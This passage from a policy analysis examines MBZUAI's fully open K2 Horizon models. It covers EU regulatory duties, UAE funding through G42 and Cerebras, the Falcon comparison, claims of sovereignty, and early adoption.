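The open-source exemption applies to developers who release a model under a free and open licence, publish its weights, architecture and information on how to use it, and do not charge for access. K2 Horizon appears to meet these conditions. If it does, IFM would also not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the models, or appoint a representative in the EU.

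IFM must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting website owners' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of the training content in the Commission's format. The technical report contains much of the necessary information, but the summary has to cover every training stage, including the data that IFM has not released.

The rules do little about people who remove the safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing requests uses a tiny fraction of that.

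## Why does the United Arab Emirates back fully open models?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) supports MBZUAI as part of a plan to earn more from artificial intelligence and depend less on oil. Emirati institutions also present the K2 models as a step towards national independence. Independence is a good reason to build a model, but the wish for influence abroad and the need to recruit researchers better explain why the models are published, since a country has just as much control over a model it keeps private.

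### The university, the companies and the chips

*UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* links the UAE's push into AI to its effort to diversify away from oil and gas. The country wants AI to contribute 20% of its non-oil economy by 2031, according to Digital Watch's *UAE university bets on AI to secure global talent*. MBZUAI, which opened in 2020, supplies some of the people for this push. It has hired more than 100 faculty members and recruited students from 49 countries, all on full scholarships.

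MBZUAI works closely with G42, which *What Eric Xing's Abu Dhabi project says about the next phase* (Goldman, 2025) describes as a state-backed AI conglomerate. When the two launched K2 Think in September 2025, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was also on MBZUAI's board and on Abu Dhabi's AI and Advanced Technology Council, according to MBZUAI. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and G42's chairman, praised the model on social media as a step in taking AI "from the UAE to the world" (The National, *UAE's MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a smaller AI system to rival OpenAI*, 2025).

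Abu Dhabi's largest AI projects are data centres, which depend on the United States. The two governments announced an AI partnership during President Trump's visit in May 2025. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes it as a framework for securing AI models, chips and data and for investment in both directions. The plans include a campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. G42 needs American permission to import the most advanced chips, and in November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised it to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 NVIDIA GB300s.

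K2 needs little computing power compared with the planned campus. IFM used fewer than 2,000 H200 chips for K2 Think V2, according to the Financial Times' *UAE launches 'sovereign' open AI model to counter Chinese rivals*. At 700 watts each, 2,000 chips draw 1.4 megawatts, or about 0.03% of the planned campus's capacity, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. They could pre-train the whole K2 Horizon family in about four months, based on the earlier estimate of 5.9 million chip-hours.

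### Who pays for IFM?

Goldman calls MBZUAI a public, state-funded university, so the government presumably pays for most of IFM's work. Tuition can't be an important source of income if every student has a full scholarship. The technical report doesn't name a funder or the owner of the training servers, which it describes as part of a fleet shared with other work.

The best evidence of the university's spending power is its purchases from the chip maker Cerebras, which brought the company roughly $316 million in 2025. The university also accounted for 77.9% of the money customers owed Cerebras at the end of that year, according to a company filing quoted by PolicyRisk.

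G42 had been Cerebras's main customer until then, but its share of the company's revenue fell from 85% in 2024 to 24% in 2025. Based on the revenue totals in Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026), revenue from G42 fell from about $247 million to $122 million. Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* treats G42 and MBZUAI as related entities and Cerebras's dependence on them as the company's most glaring risk. The university may therefore have taken over part of a national purchasing programme, although the revenue figures alone can't prove it.

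K2 Horizon was trained on NVIDIA chips, and none of this money paid for them. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, pre-training all six models would cost about $18 million, not counting staff, experiments, synthetic data or later training. That is less than 6% of what MBZUAI's purchases brought Cerebras in one year. Sacra's *Cerebras Revenue Concentrated in G42* reports that G42 and Cerebras together built supercomputers for other regional models, including Jais and Sherkala.

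### The reasons IFM and the government give

Xing's main argument is scientific. At the launch of K2 Horizon in September 2026, he said in MBZUAI's statement that progress in AI depends on being able to examine and improve the technology, not only use it through a developer's service. In January he had told the Financial Times that even open-weight models carry a risk if users don't know how the developer made them. The Express Tribune reported on launch day that he also wanted K2 Horizon to show policymakers and regulators that a model can be open and still perform competitively.

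In July 2025, Xing also told Goldman that MBZUAI was part of the UAE's effort to build soft power in AI. He described the university as an "ambassador center" for American research norms such as open source and intellectual freedom, and argued that the United States needs such institutions if it wants influence in AI. This role makes the university useful to the United States, whose approval the UAE needs to import chips, though Xing did not make that connection himself.

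By January 2026, he was presenting K2 as a Western alternative to Chinese open-weight models and saying that no other existed yet. That was an exaggeration, since OpenAI and NVIDIA had already released strong open-weight models. K2 Horizon is also an awkward example of such an alternative because it learned many of its agentic skills from Chinese models.

Recruitment is an older aim. The UAE Embassy (2024) listed attracting international talent and companies among the country's initiatives in a paper on technology policy. At the K2 Horizon launch, MBZUAI said its three offices let it develop models in the UAE while drawing on talent elsewhere. Open releases probably help recruitment because researchers can show future employers exactly what they built. Digital Watch reports that MBZUAI's professors do not have to seek research grants.

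Arabic is one reason the UAE builds its own models, but MBZUAI did not mention it in the K2 Horizon launch statement. IFM had given Arabic a large place in the tokenizer, and the separate Jais family serves Arabic speakers directly. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *MBZUAI Unveils K2 Think V2* describes Jais 2, an open-weight model from December 2025, as part of a strategy to make the UAE a producer of AI and not only a consumer.

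A national model can also reflect local knowledge, but K2 Horizon has no clear advantage there. On questions about the UAE's leadership, the K2 Team measured 66.5% accuracy for the flagship and 77.9% for China's Kimi K3. On general questions about the country, the flagship scored 92.2% and Kimi K3 scored 95.2%.

### Falcon and the limits of Emirati openness

Full openness is IFM's policy rather than the whole country's. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), an Abu Dhabi government research body, has released its Falcon models under more restrictive terms.

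TII released Falcon 40B in 2023 under a licence that required royalties from some commercial users, but soon switched to Apache 2.0. It released the larger Falcon 180B under a separate licence, which banned some uses and required permission to offer the model as a hosted service. Falcon 3, from December 2024, also came with an acceptable-use policy. K2 Horizon's Apache 2.0 licence has no such conditions.

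The difference in training data is larger. For the early Falcon models, TII published about 600 billion of the roughly 5 trillion tokens in RefinedWeb, a collection of web text. IFM published far more text for K2 Horizon, including text from sources other than the web.

Abu Dhabi supports closed AI too. The Financial Times reports that its state-backed fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, and that the emirate plans a large data-centre cluster for the OpenAI-led Stargate project. The government is therefore backing several approaches at once, including K2, a relatively cheap one, rather than committing to open models on principle.

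### Are the models sovereign?

In January 2026, MBZUAI called K2 Think V2 "fully sovereign" and linked the model to the UAE's technological independence. AB magazine describes sovereign AI as a country's home-grown capabilities and local control over data, models and infrastructure.

K2 Think V2 met this standard only in part. IFM now had its own base model, and Xing called the result "top to bottom homemade". But some of the training data came from foreign companies and their models, and IFM relied on US-based cloud services, according to the Financial Times.

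In its K2 Horizon launch statement, MBZUAI wrote of AI systems "developed by national institutions and shared openly with the world". The trade newsletter Middle East AI News described K2 Horizon as "sovereign", a word MBZUAI did not use in the statement. MBZUAI's wording suits the models better because they rely on foreign suppliers at almost every stage of production.

| What IFM relied on | Supplier | If the supplier stopped cooperating |
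|---|---|---|
| Training chips | NVIDIA and Intel | Existing servers would still work, but IFM would struggle to expand or replace them |
| Backup storage for checkpoints | Amazon | IFM would have to store them elsewhere |
| Main teacher models | OpenAI, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek | IFM could keep using the weights it has, but might not get newer ones |
| Public download sites | Hugging Face and GitHub | Anyone with a copy could publish it on another site |

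K2 Horizon gives the UAE valuable control over how it uses the models, but not over its future supply of models. If the United States stopped all exports of AI chips to the UAE, a ministry with its own servers could keep running K2 Horizon, fine-tune it on private documents and repair faults without contacting any foreign company. However, IFM might be unable to train a competitive successor.

A ministry would get most of the same independence from a foreign model under a permissive licence, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. K2 Horizon's main advantage for the UAE is that IFM has the complete data and the staff who know how to train the next version. Publishing the data doesn't add to this advantage, since IFM would have the data anyway. Publication mainly benefits other countries and outside researchers, who can inspect and adapt the models without IFM's permission.

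### What outside observers make of it

Most of the independent comments concern K2 Think V2. Keegan McBride, an adviser at the Tony Blair Institute, told the Financial Times that the K2 developers had earned respect among open-source developers and that the UAE continued to "punch above their weight". Micah Hill-Smith, the head of Artificial Analysis, called K2 Think V2 the most intelligent model at its level of openness. MBZUAI had paid Artificial Analysis to test the model before the launch and used the results to promote it, though the payment doesn't make the scores wrong.

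Jasper Dekoninck, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich who had criticised the first K2 Think, acknowledged that IFM now checked its training data for test questions. He was less impressed by the title of best fully open-source model, because there are so few such models. The same objection applies to the claim that K2 Horizon is the largest.

Goldman sees a diplomatic and commercial purpose. She thinks the UAE does not expect to win the AI race but wants "a seat at the table" and partnerships with American companies. EnterpriseAM emphasises finance, and presents Cerebras's share offering as the first time US markets put a price on Abu Dhabi's AI strategy. The university's large orders contributed to the revenue that investors were valuing, but this is weak evidence about why IFM publishes its models, because Cerebras would have earned the same money if the models were closed.

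Xing does not deny the political purpose, but he argues that openness benefits people outside the two leading AI powers and puts pressure on closed developers. He also told the Financial Times that publishing the data and recipe leaves IFM with "nothing we can hide". That is a fair answer to doubts about K2 Think V2 but a weaker one for K2 Horizon, because users cannot inspect its later training data.

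Soft power also requires people to use the models. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports the view that leading American labs could lose ground if Chinese models become the easiest for developers to adopt. The UAE faces the same competition, and K2 Horizon's openness appeals more to researchers than to companies that mainly want the best performance.

### Use since September 2026

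The clearest documented use of the K2 Horizon models so far is the Arabic model family Jais 3. It shows that they are useful as a starting point, but it is not independent adoption because IFM helped make it.

MBZUAI is training 80,000 federal employees to work with AI agents. It mentioned this programme in the K2 Horizon launch statement but did not say that the employees would use K2 Horizon. The programme is therefore evidence of the university's role in the state, but not of demand for its models.

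Outside developers have tested and compressed some of the smaller models. Combs lists Ollama and Unsloth, two popular tools for running or fine-tuning models, among the places where people can get K2 Horizon. This makes the models easier to try, but it is weak evidence that many organisations rely on them. Regular use by a foreign government or a company with no ties to Abu Dhabi would be stronger evidence that openness is bringing the UAE influence.
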